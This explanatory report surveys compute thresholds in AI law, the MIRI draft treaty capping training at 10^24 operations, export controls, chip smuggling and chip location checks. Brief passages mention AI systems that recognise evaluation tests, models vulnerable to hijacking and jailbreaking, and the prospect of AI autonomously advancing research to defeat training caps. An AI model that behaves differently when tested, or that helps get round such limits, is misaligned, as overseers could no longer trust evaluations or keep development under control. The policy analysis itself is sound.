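New York's RAISE Act originally covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million. The final version adopts California's definition of the models it covers, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A new office in the state's financial regulator will write the detailed rules. Illinois has since enacted a law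 on frontier models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

The federal government may challenge the state laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to contest state AI laws that they consider too burdensome, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). By its own terms, California's law does not apply where federal law overrides it.

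### How to count the operations in a training run

A language model reads its training text in tokens, pieces that are usually a little shorter than a word. For each token, the model makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter: a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. This gives a simple estimate:

training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

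Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which the company released for anyone to download in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens. So its training took

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

Meta's paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), gives the same figure. The model's training compute is nearly four times the European threshold but well below the American ones.

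The Commission's guidelines also allow an estimate from hardware, which multiplies the number of chips by how long they ran and the speed they achieved. Meta reported about 31 million hours of H100 time for this model. The two methods agree if the chips averaged about a third of their maximum speed, which is normal. The hardware method would be more useful to an inspector, who could check the chips and running time without trusting the developer's description of the model.

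If Meta used 16,000 chips throughout, the run lasted between eleven and twelve weeks and passed 10^25 operations after about three. Meta could tell before training began that the run would pass 10^25, because it had already chosen the number of parameters and planned the amount of text. Under a rule like the EU's, a notice at the start would leave more than eleven weeks before the end of training, compared with about eight under a rule that applied only once the run had passed 10^25.

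A model's total training compute is harder to predict when much of it comes after the main run. Developers may continue reinforcement learning for as long as the model improves. A company that finished its main run at 9 × 10^24 operations might cross the European threshold months later without planning to. The guidelines therefore require companies to keep a running total throughout a model's life, including after its release.

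### Harmless models above the threshold

By June 2025, the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Far fewer had passed 10^26. In October, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that outside analysts estimated that only a few models, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, exceeded California's threshold, but expected other major companies to cross it soon.

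Both groups will grow as companies buy more and faster chips. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models will have passed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 will have passed 10^26 (both are 90% ranges). They also expect the number of new models above each threshold to rise every year.

A model above the threshold need not be dangerous. Llama 3.1 405B was among the best open models when Meta released it, but newer models had overtaken it within a year or so. The AI Act requires the maker of such a model to do paperwork and testing, and lets it ask for an exemption. A ban on training above 10^25 floating-point operations would have prevented Meta from building the model, along with the makers of the other models on Epoch's list. A threshold that covers a tolerable number of models for a reporting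 duty may therefore cover far too many for a ban.

Kumar and Manning also tested a moving threshold, which would cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the computation of the largest run so far. In their median forecast, it would cover only 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. Such a rule would keep the regulator's workload steady, but a model dangerous enough to cover one year could fall outside it the next just because someone else had trained a larger one.

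### Capable models below the threshold

The Chinese company DeepSeek released a model called V3 in December 2024. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion for any one token, because its design sends each token to a few specialized parts of the network. Only the parameters in use count toward the operations performed. DeepSeek reported training on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the main run took about

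6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

That is a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the Californian one.

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which it had made by training V3 further with reinforcement learning. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's reasoning model o1 on several mathematics and programming tests. In a paper in *Nature* that September, DeepSeek put the extra training at about 147,000 chip-hours, compared with 2.8 million for V3. R1's total training compute, including V3's, was still only about a third of the European threshold.

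R1's low compute total did not make it safe. The Carnegie Endowment cites tests that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body, ran on DeepSeek's latest models as of October 2025. These models were far more vulnerable than similar OpenAI and Anthropic models to hijacking, in which an outsider takes over an agent, and to jailbreaking, in which a user gets around the safeguards. California's threshold would not have covered the DeepSeek models either.

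A more recent case is GLM-5, which the Chinese company Zhipu AI released with open weights in February 2026. It uses about 40 billion parameters per token and was trained on 28.5 trillion tokens in its main training, which comes to about 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP. By Zhipu's figures, it solved 77.8% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 solved 80.9%. The compute total excludes reinforcement learning, which would have to add almost half as much again for GLM-5 to cross the European threshold.

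These cases are weaker evidence against thresholds than they first appear. OpenAI had previewed o1 four months before R1 came out, and the run behind o1 probably used more than 10^25 operations. If the largest runs reach a new capability first, a threshold can alert governments to it before models trained with less compute catch up. But four months is little time to respond, and after that anyone could download R1.

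A missed model is also a bigger problem for a ban than for a reporting law. The Commission can still designate GLM-5 if it learns that the model is unusually capable. Under a ban at 10^25 FLOP, someone could train a dangerous model with 7 × 10^24 FLOP without breaking the rule, so inspectors would have no violation to warn them. One draft treaty would set the limit at 10^24, which would have covered both V3 and GLM-5, along with many weaker models.

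### Is training computation a good enough proxy?

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend thresholds on the grounds that more computation generally produces a more capable model, and that capability is related to risk. Developers can calculate the amount of computation cheaply before training, and outsiders can check it. It also rises with the cost of a model, so the duties fall mostly on companies that can afford them. Heim and Koessler recommend using the threshold only as a first filter, to select models for closer examination. A developer's further duties should depend on the results of that examination, because computation alone is too imprecise a measure of the danger.

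Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research laboratory, argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between computation and risk is too unstable for this. She points to small models that outperform much larger ones, such as Meta's Llama 3 8B (2024), which beat Falcon 180B, released by a laboratory in Abu Dhabi in 2023. By the formula above, the Meta model took about a fifth as much computation to train. Better data, training on the outputs of stronger models, and longer reasoning when the model is in use can raise performance while adding little or no training computation. Hooker prefers thresholds that change over time, combined with other measures of risk.

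Heim and Koessler can accept most of these examples, because they never proposed to let everything below the threshold go unexamined forever. The Falcon example also compares an older model with a newer one. Among models built at the same time with similar methods, the one trained with more compute usually performs better. Hooker would reply that a law stays in force for years, so comparisons across time are the ones that matter for it.

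R1 and GLM-5 later bore out Hooker's warning that capable models would soon fall below fixed thresholds. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) reached a similar conclusion within weeks of R1's release. The companies that pass 10^26 still include those with the strongest models, as Heim and Koessler would expect. Thresholds therefore remain a reasonable way to find the companies at the frontier, but they no longer reliably catch every model with a given dangerous ability.

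Adjusting the number can't fix both errors, because the threshold would have to rise to exclude the harmless models that cross it as chips get cheaper, and fall to catch the capable models that stay below it as algorithms improve. California's legislature anticipated part of this problem. It included a finding in the law that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. It also ordered the state's technology department to recommend any changes to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them and whether outsiders can verify it, and both criteria favor computation over most other measures.

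A law could also set its threshold by spending instead of compute. A Michigan bill would cover any company that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on any single model, according to the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. DeepSeek valued the computing time for V3's final training run at about $5.6 million, so the model would have met the $5 million threshold. But auditors can dispute what belongs in a budget more easily than how long a chip ran.

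The federal government has chosen to measure capability directly. An order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 covers models that reach a threshold set through classified benchmarking, according to Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, and companies can voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they share it with trusted partners. This approach could catch a model like R1, however little computation went into it. But benchmarking requires a model that can already be tested, so the warning comes near the end of development, perhaps months later than a compute threshold would have given it. A good result is also less reassuring if the model recognized the test.

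### Bills that would go beyond reporting

By early December 2026, Congress was considering three serious bills on frontier AI. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would let the government block dangerous models and that none would override stronger state laws. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before each release. Hashim and colleagues write that this would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach. This suggests that the administration's review is less voluntary in practice than it is under the terms of the June order.

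The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft in the House, comes closest to limiting precursors. It would let CAISI require companies to stay within limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the "inputs to the development of frontier models". Computation is one such input, so the agency might be able to cap the size of a training run. No existing American or European compute threshold does this. The commerce secretary's power to issue emergency orders halting development would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months.

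## A draft treaty that bans training above 10^24 operations

No country yet limits the size of a training run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) is a draft treaty that would. Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), including Peter Barnett, wrote it. MIRI is a nonprofit that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. The United States and China would adopt the treaty's fifteen articles first, and other countries would join later. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The halt on developing it would last until researchers knew how to build it safely, which might take decades.

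### The limits

Under the draft, anyone may train a model with up to 10^22 floating-point operations without telling the authorities. Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer must report the run in advance to a new international office, the Coalition Technical Body, and let its staff examine the code and training data. An American and a Chinese inspector at the site must then both approve the run in writing. The code may use only methods on an approved list. The office can ask for copies of the model during training and pause the run if the model shows worrying abilities. The draft bans training above 10^24, although the office may make exceptions, such as for safety tests, medical technology and self-driving cars.

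The limit for further training of an existing model is 10^23 operations. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models that had passed 10^24 by mid-2025. Many have public weights, so governments could not stop people from running them, but they could try to prevent large improvements. Without this smaller limit, a developer could make a finished frontier model much more capable with a fraction of the original computation, as DeepSeek did when it turned V3 into R1.

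The draft also restricts hardware, which it measures in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is enough AI chips to match the computing speed of one Nvidia H100, about 10^15 operations per second. Any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors monitor, and governments would have 120 days to find and register all such clusters. Chips form a cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their machines together carry more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they work on a task together. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares this to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory.

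Owners of larger clusters would keep their chips and could go on running existing models. A small laboratory might have to move its chips to a bigger data center and use them remotely. If inspectors could not determine what a set of chips was doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

Governments would assume that anyone who trains above the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so inspectors would not need to prove intent. The 1946 plan for uranium would also have spared inspectors from proving intent.

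### Why the draft restricts training, chips and research together

According to Barnett, a training cap works only if dangerous models require large clusters that inspectors monitor, and if any model small enough to be legal is harmless. A cap does not by itself make either condition true.

If governments limited training but did not track chips, a country could train in a secret data center and nobody could check whether it was obeying the limit. If they tracked chips but did not limit training, a company could declare 100,000 chips and use them to build the system the agreement is meant to prevent. If they did both but did not restrict research, better algorithms would eventually let someone train a dangerous model with less than 10^24 operations, and later with fewer than 16 chips. The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training methods and better AI chips.

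The draft affects people who may be doing nothing dangerous, namely developers of large models, owners of mid-sized clusters, and researchers who want to make AI cheaper. Scher and colleagues call the research restrictions controversial and normally a bad idea, but they see no way to stop progress by limiting computation alone.

### Who could change the numbers

The thresholds are guesses, and Scher and colleagues expect negotiators to revise them. Once the agreement was in force, the head of the technical office could change the training limits or the cluster size immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it. The council would at first have two members, the United States and China, and each could veto any change. The office would test models trained with 10^22 to 10^24 operations to check whether the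 limits still made sense. If those models kept improving, methods must have advanced despite the research restrictions.

Requiring both countries to agree protects the limits from short-term pressure to relax them, as Scher and colleagues point out. But it also makes the limits hard to tighten. If algorithms improved and the United States wanted to lower the cap to 10^23, an emergency order could do that for a month, but the cap would return to 10^24 if China then refused. A government that prefers a looser cap can wait, because a fixed cap permits more capable models every time algorithms improve.

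### How long a run on 16 chips would take

The cluster limit is supposed to make secret training impractically slow. Chips in a real training run spend part of their time waiting for data, so assume that they reach 50% of their maximum speed. Sixteen H100s then perform

16 × 10^15 × 0.5 = 8 × 10^15 FLOP per second.

To reach the cap they need

10^24 / (8 × 10^15) = 1.25 × 10^8 seconds, or about four years.

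The largest known training runs in 2025 took about 5 × 10^26 operations. Repeating one of them on 16 chips would take about 2,000 years.

Scher and colleagues estimate that reaching the cap would take two years, because they assume the chips use a less precise number format that makes an H100 about twice as fast. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* (2025) says that such a run would be longer than any before it and that somebody might detect it. A developer must report any run above 10^22 before starting it, so a secret run of this size would break the rules from its first day. In the timing condition, T would be at least two years, which leaves a long time for an employee to inform the authorities and for governments to respond.

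The calculation assumes that the violator has only 16 chips. More chips shorten the run in proportion, if they can work together efficiently:

| H100s, at 50% of maximum speed | Time to 10^24 | Time to 5 × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 years | 2,000 years |
| 1,000 | 23 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 2.3 days | 3.2 years |
| 100,000 | 5.6 hours | 3.8 months |

A thousand undeclared chips would violate the agreement, but inspectors might not find them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* that hidden sites become much harder to detect below about 10,000 H100-equivalents. MIRI concedes that the 16-chip limit "probably isn't reliably monitorable". The warning of two to four years therefore applies only if a violator breaks the training rule but obeys the chip rule, and someone willing to break both could pass the cap in weeks.

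The limit on further training gives less protection even against a violator with 16 chips, who could perform 10^23 operations in less than five months, or in about ten weeks with the faster number format. DeepSeek's extra training for R1, which used 147,000 chip-hours, would take about a year on 16 chips. Memory is an obstacle, since 16 H100s hold only about 1.3 terabytes. The weights of the largest open models take up most of that, and ordinary training needs several times as much memory as the weights. But a smaller model would fit, and a large one might too if the developer adjusted only a small part of it.

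A violator might also split a training run across many small sites, each below the limit. The draft forbids this, but enforcement would depend on detecting that the sites were working together. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or, if that failed, lowering their maximum size. Inspectors would then have to search more homes and offices.

Declared data centers carry a different risk, because the draft lets them keep their chips. A government that expelled the inspectors from a site with 100,000 H100s could exceed the cap within hours. Other governments would know immediately, so D would be close to zero. If a dangerous model required 5 × 10^26 operations, they would have nearly four months to respond, but if 10^24 were enough, they would have only hours. At a site with ten times as many chips, the four months would fall to less than two weeks.

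Scher and colleagues acknowledge this concern. Destroying existing chips and the factories that make them might lengthen the breakout time to a decade or more. They decided against it because running today's models is valuable and because they think monitoring will work.

The draft's deadlines for investigating suspected cheating are short by the standards of arms control. A country accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council could then order an inspection, and the country would have to admit the inspectors within 24 hours. But the council's two members, the United States and China, must both agree to an inspection, so each could block one on its own territory. The other would then have to rely on its intelligence agencies and on an article that allows any country in the treaty to take "Protective Actions", which range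 from sabotage and the seizure of chips to military strikes as a last resort.

### What other proposals would ban

Three other proposals from 2025 also set a maximum size for training runs. They are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by the physicist Anthony Aguirre. *A Narrow Path* is a later and more detailed plan than the treaty Miotti proposed with Akash Wasil in 2023. Koopmanschap and Barten compare the limits:

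| Proposal | Bans training above | Requires a license or monitoring above | Fastest machine allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22 | No maximum; monitoring above 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | Not specified | Not specified |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^19 FLOP/s, about 10,000 H100s |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^20 FLOP/s, about 100,000 H100s |

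A ban at 10^27 operations would not have stopped any training run in 2025, when the largest were about half that size. That threshold makes sense if the models of that time were tolerable under license and the danger comes from larger ones. A ban at 10^25 would start at about the scale of GPT-4, the first model to pass that mark. This threshold suits someone who accepts models of about that scale but thinks nobody understands larger ones well enough to allow more of them.

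Scher and colleagues expect models trained with 10^24 operations to be harmless with the algorithms of 2025. They chose such a low limit because nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model requires, and because the amount will fall as algorithms improve. MIRI calls even this limit a gamble, since it would fail if 10^24 operations turned out to be enough for superintelligence.

How much warning a proposal gives depends on how fast it lets machines run, as well as on its training limit. Miotti and colleagues would cap the speed of machines, and the fastest one they allow would take more than three years to perform 5 × 10^26 operations. The fastest one Aguirre allows would take less than four months. The MIRI draft, by Scher and colleagues, would let a declared site be any size, though the council could limit how many new chips the world produces each year. If a country abandoned its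 commitments and used its largest lawful machine, the plan by Miotti and colleagues would therefore give other governments more time than the MIRI draft, even though it permits training runs a thousand times larger.

### Is the cap too low?

The obvious objection to the MIRI draft is that it bans training runs of a size that has already produced many widely used models, none of which has caused a catastrophe. DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM-5 all exceed the cap. The largest runs of 2025 used 500 times as much computation as the cap allows, and European law begins to require risk assessments at ten times the cap.

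Even so, nobody could train another model like them without a special exemption. A company might want to do so because it has cleaner data, because existing models handle its customers' language badly, or because it does not want to depend on a foreign supplier. MIRI estimates that a run of 10^24 operations costs about a million dollars, so the ban would affect small companies and universities as well as large companies. It would also forbid a developer to train a safer replacement for a model already in use, if the replacement took as much computation.

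The same objection applies to the 16-chip limit. A limit of 64 H100s would be enough if the goal were to make an undeclared cluster take fifty years to match the largest training run of 2025, even after better algorithms had cut the computation needed tenfold. The higher limit would affect fewer laboratories and give inspectors fewer small clusters to look for.

Part of MIRI's answer is that people could keep using existing models, including those trained with far more than 10^24 operations, and could train them further with up to 10^23 operations. This concession is substantial because it preserves most of what businesses and the public use AI for today. It does less for people who need a new model. Companies that had trained the largest models before the agreement would keep them, while newcomers could build only smaller ones. Developers would also have a reason to rush their biggest runs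 before the deadline. Barnett similarly worries that governments might stockpile chips if they expected a ban.

Allowing people to keep running existing models is safe only if those models are safe. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2025, it was not obvious that running existing models could do much to advance superintelligence. MIRI also thought it plausible that AI systems could carry out frontier AI research on their own within a couple of years. If governments adopted the agreement after AI systems could do this, the models they allowed people to run could help design algorithms that would make the training cap ineffective. Inspectors would then have to monitor what models do as well as what developers train, which is much harder.

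MIRI's other answer, about the margin for better algorithms, weakens the objection considerably. The safety record applies to particular models, not to every model trained with the same amount of computation. A run of 5 × 10^26 operations using the methods of 2027 would produce a more capable model than any from 2025, and the good record of earlier models would be little evidence that it was safe.

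How large the margin should be depends on how fast algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls to a third every year. At that rate, a run at the cap would match the capability of the largest 2025 runs in five to six years. Barnett gives a range of published estimates as high as a factor of 60 a year, which would use up the same margin in about 18 months. MIRI imagined the agreement taking effect one to two years after November 2025. At that point the cap would still be very cautious if the slow estimate is right, but little or none of the margin would be left if the fast one is.

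But the draft also guards against better algorithms by requiring inspectors to check that every run above 10^22 operations uses only approved methods, which makes the low cap harder to justify. If the checks are reliable, a company that repeated Meta's run of 3.8 × 10^25 operations with the methods and data of 2024 would get roughly the model Meta released, so banning the run would prevent very little. If the checks are unreliable, a company might also use a forbidden method undetected in a run just below 10^24.

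A defender of the cap could reply that the same mistake by an inspector does more damage in a larger run. That is a good reason to demand more evidence as runs get bigger, but not to ban all runs above 10^24 operations. Inspectors could approve larger runs once they had shown that they could recognize new methods in smaller ones. The draft leaves some room for this, because the technical office may permit runs above the cap for activities it considers safe.

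People who accept all these arguments may still disagree about the limit, because they disagree about the danger. MIRI compares AI developers to a driver in fog who knows there is a cliff somewhere ahead and should brake hard. Scher and colleagues say that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%. Anyone who agrees with that figure will probably accept the loss of many harmless models to reduce the risk. Someone who thinks the chance is far smaller, or that a catastrophe would require much larger runs than any so far, has good reason to prefer a limit closer to 10^27.

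### The obstacles its drafters see

Scher and colleagues thought their plan would be technically sufficient if governments carried it out in late 2025. They warned that changes in AI could make it less effective, and cited models that improve by reasoning for longer as an early sign. An approach to AI that needed few specialized chips would be worse, since inspectors would be counting chips that developers no longer needed in large numbers. They kept the same training and cluster limits in the version they presented at a conference on safe and ethical AI in 2026, although algorithms had improved in the meantime.

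They write that the political will for such an agreement does not exist and that the agreement would have drawbacks. The United States would give up its lead in AI, inspections could expose military and commercial secrets, and governments could misuse the power to monitor computing and researchers. They estimate that a halt by the United States alone might gain only six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A halt by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, might gain a couple of years.

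They therefore propose starting with easier steps. The two governments would first track their own chips, set up direct lines between senior officials and notify each other of large training runs, and only later negotiate limits. MIRI argues that political will often appears suddenly, perhaps after a crisis or a near miss. Waiting for a crisis is risky, because it might come from a model that already exists, and a ban on further training would not stop people from running that model.

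## Limits on accumulating chips: export controls, tracking and smuggling

The MIRI draft gives years of warning only if violators cannot secretly gather large numbers of chips. No government has banned everyone from accumulating chips, but the United States has tried since 2022 to keep the best AI chips out of China. That effort is the longest test so far of whether a state can deny chips to buyers who badly want them.

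### From the factory to the data center

Making an AI chip depends on a few hard-to-replace companies. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. TSMC uses them to make almost all of the most advanced processors. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough for AI work. TSMC also dominates the advanced packaging that joins processor and memory into a finished chip. Koopmanschap and Barten see no alternative to its packaging on a comparable scale.

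Inspectors could count at each of these steps and compare the counts. The number of silicon wafers entering a TSMC factory limits the number of processors that can come out. An H100 has five working stacks of memory, so 100,000 H100s need 500,000 stacks. If the memory makers had delivered 600,000, the packaging company would have to account for the other 100,000, which is enough for another 20,000 chips. Some might be scrap, which inspectors could ask to see.

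After packaging, manufacturers mount the chips in servers, often eight to a machine, and sell them to data centers directly or through distributors. After that, counting the chips depends on every buyer reporting where the machines went next. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a regime in which inspectors would follow each new chip from the factory until it is installed in a monitored building. Governments would refuse transfers to anywhere else by default, and any factory whose output inspectors could not track would have to stop production. They expect this to work today because nobody could build a factory for frontier chips in secret. Inspectors would then have to search only for chips sold before the agreement.

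### Four years of American export controls

The American rules are much weaker than that. They restrict sales to certain countries and leave everyone else free to accumulate chips. The government has also changed them often.

| Date | Change in American policy |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Sellers need a license to send China chips that combine high computing speed with fast links to other chips |
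| October 2023 | The license requirement extends to fast chips with slower links |
| December 2024 | New controls cover high-bandwidth memory |
| April 2025 | The government restricts the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China |
| May 2025 | The Trump administration drops a Biden rule that would have capped chip sales to most countries |
| July 2025 | The government says it will allow H20 sales again |
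| December 2025 | President Trump decides to allow sales of the H200, a stronger chip than the H100, in return for 25% of the proceeds |
| 2026 | The Commerce Department tightens rules on exports through third countries and on remote use of chips |

Under the first rule, Nvidia could still sell China the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s and reported using 2.8 million chip-hours, which is about eight weeks on that many chips. Slower links are one proposed way to separate harmless chips from those suitable for large training runs, but the H800's link speed did not stop a capable team. A much tighter limit might work better, but it would also hamper more lawful uses.

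The 2023 rule, by contrast, was too broad. It covered the RTX 4090, a graphics card that Nvidia sold mainly to gamers, so Nvidia had to make a slower version for Chinese customers.

The H200 decision has had less effect than either side expected. The government still considers H200 licenses case by case, but Nvidia has stopped selling the chip in China, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Still, such reversals do more damage to an upstream ban than to a rule against dangerous conduct, which a government can relax and later tighten and lose little. Chips sold during a relaxed year stay in use for years, so the buyer is closer to building the forbidden AI when the rule returns.

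Congress may soon put stricter rules into law. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to add three bills to the annual defense bill, and Faisal writes that his was the last approval they needed. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales to China of chips in the class of Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines. The Chip Security Act would require companies to keep track of advanced chips after export. None of the three is law yet, but Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so adding them to it is an unusually reliable way to enact them. When lawmakers first moved to include the measures in July, China's government objected, calling them a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs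 as threat to global supply chains*).

### Smuggling, and how long it goes on

At a Senate hearing on the day Scott agreed to the bills, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. He had long denied it, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Huang said Nvidia had followed the export rules and could not control what happened further along the supply chain. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) quotes him as saying the problem lay with "our customers' customers' customer".

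Huang's account of one customer shows how slowly a suspicion can lead to action. In 2024 he learned that the US government was investigating whether Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore, was diverting chips to China. Nvidia tried to check its shipments to Megaspeed. Data centers often leave new servers in their boxes for weeks or months, and Huang testified that Megaspeed did not seem to want Nvidia to look at all the boxes. Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, Nvidia says it has found no proof, and the Justice Department is still investigating. Nearly two years after Huang heard of the suspicion, if not more, nobody has publicly established whether a violation took place. The MIRI draft's deadlines of a few days look very ambitious by comparison.

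Justice Department prosecutions give some idea of how long chip smuggling can go undetected. In August 2025 the department charged two people who ran a small California company with illegally exporting AI chips to China for 33 months, from October 2022 to July 2025. In a Texas case, a businessman and his company pleaded guilty over a scheme that lasted about seven months, from October 2024 to May 2025, and exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of H100s and H200s.

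Neither figure measures D directly. Investigators may watch a scheme long before they make an arrest, so the real delay could be shorter, but the figures also leave out smugglers who were never caught. In the hypothetical case where the harm comes 17 months after someone starts to fill a data center, a delay of seven months would leave ten months to respond, while a delay of 33 months would end 16 months after the harm.

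Chip smuggling can be large enough to be a serious problem. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people with illegally moving $2.5 billion of American servers and AI technology to China, according to *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), a summary of an NBC report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Prosecutors alleged that the group showed inspectors dummy servers after the real ones had gone. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for sixteen H100s, $2.5 billion would buy some 80,000. Gathered in one place and run at half speed, that many chips could have matched the largest training run of 2025 in less than five months, though the buyers were probably not all working together.

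Estimates of how many AI chips are smuggled into China vary widely. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand into the country during 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Smuggling at the low end would be tolerable for most purposes, but the high end would be enough to supply several frontier data centers.

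The American export controls are harder to enforce than a treaty would be in one respect, because China's government has no duty to help. A country that signed a treaty would have to declare its chips and admit inspectors. But a government that wanted to cheat could protect its smugglers just as well under a treaty.

### How many chips could be hidden

Sales records limit how large a secret stock of chips could be. The research group Epoch AI estimates how many AI chips manufacturers have sold and which companies own them. In the version that Koopmanschap and Barten use, the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips, and Epoch could trace 15.7 million of them, or 78%, to a particular company. Another 1.12 million were in China, without a named owner. The remaining 3.36 million belonged to small known companies and unknown owners.

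In total, about 4.5 million chips had no identified owner. This is a rough upper limit on the number that unknown owners could have held. The true figure must be much lower, because most of these chips are surely in ordinary business use. Koopmanschap and Barten put the number with no known owner at all between hundreds of thousands and millions. The upper limit also rises with sales. If Epoch's share of traced chips stayed the same, every further ten million chips sold would add about 2.2 million untraced chips.

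Nobody could hide all 3.36 million chips in one place, because at ten kilowatts for every eight chips they would draw about 4.2 gigawatts, as much as four large nuclear reactors produce. But a violator would need only 3% of them to have 100,000 chips, enough for a frontier training run. Tracing 97% of the remainder would not be enough if a violator held the rest. Counting chips at the factory prevents the remainder from growing, but it does not help find chips sold before the counting began. Inspectors depend on declarations, informants and searches for suspicious buildings to find those.

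Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't mean knowing where it is. Epoch had identified the buildings for only 15% of the chips, though it was looking just for large sites. A well-known company could declare most of its chips and hide the rest, perhaps with a government's help.

### Location checks

The Chip Security Act is meant to deal with that problem for exported chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the bill, as drafted, would let companies track the chips through visits to data centers, written statements by owners, or signals from the chips themselves.

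A trusted server can check a chip's location by timing its reply to a message. The chip signs the reply with a secret key that no other chip has. Light in an optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers in a millisecond, so if a server in Singapore gets the reply within two milliseconds, the chip is at most 200 kilometers away and cannot be in China. Delaying the reply only makes the chip seem farther away than it is. To make a distant chip seem close, someone would have to extract its key and install it in a machine near the server.

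In practice, the method can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), which cites Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. That is precise enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, which is what an export control requires. A treaty on training would need more precision, because inspectors would have to know whether 10,000 chips were in one building or spread among thirty offices in the same city. A server that is still in its box also cannot send the signals.

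The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that they could do the tracking. Nvidia's later conduct supports Foster. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use a location tool called Fleet Intelligence, but it gave no starting date. The tool already covers more than 100,000 chips, about one in 200 of those in Epoch's count. According to Voltgrid News, it depends on signed reports that only Nvidia's two newest generations of chips support, so most of the older stock would need another method.

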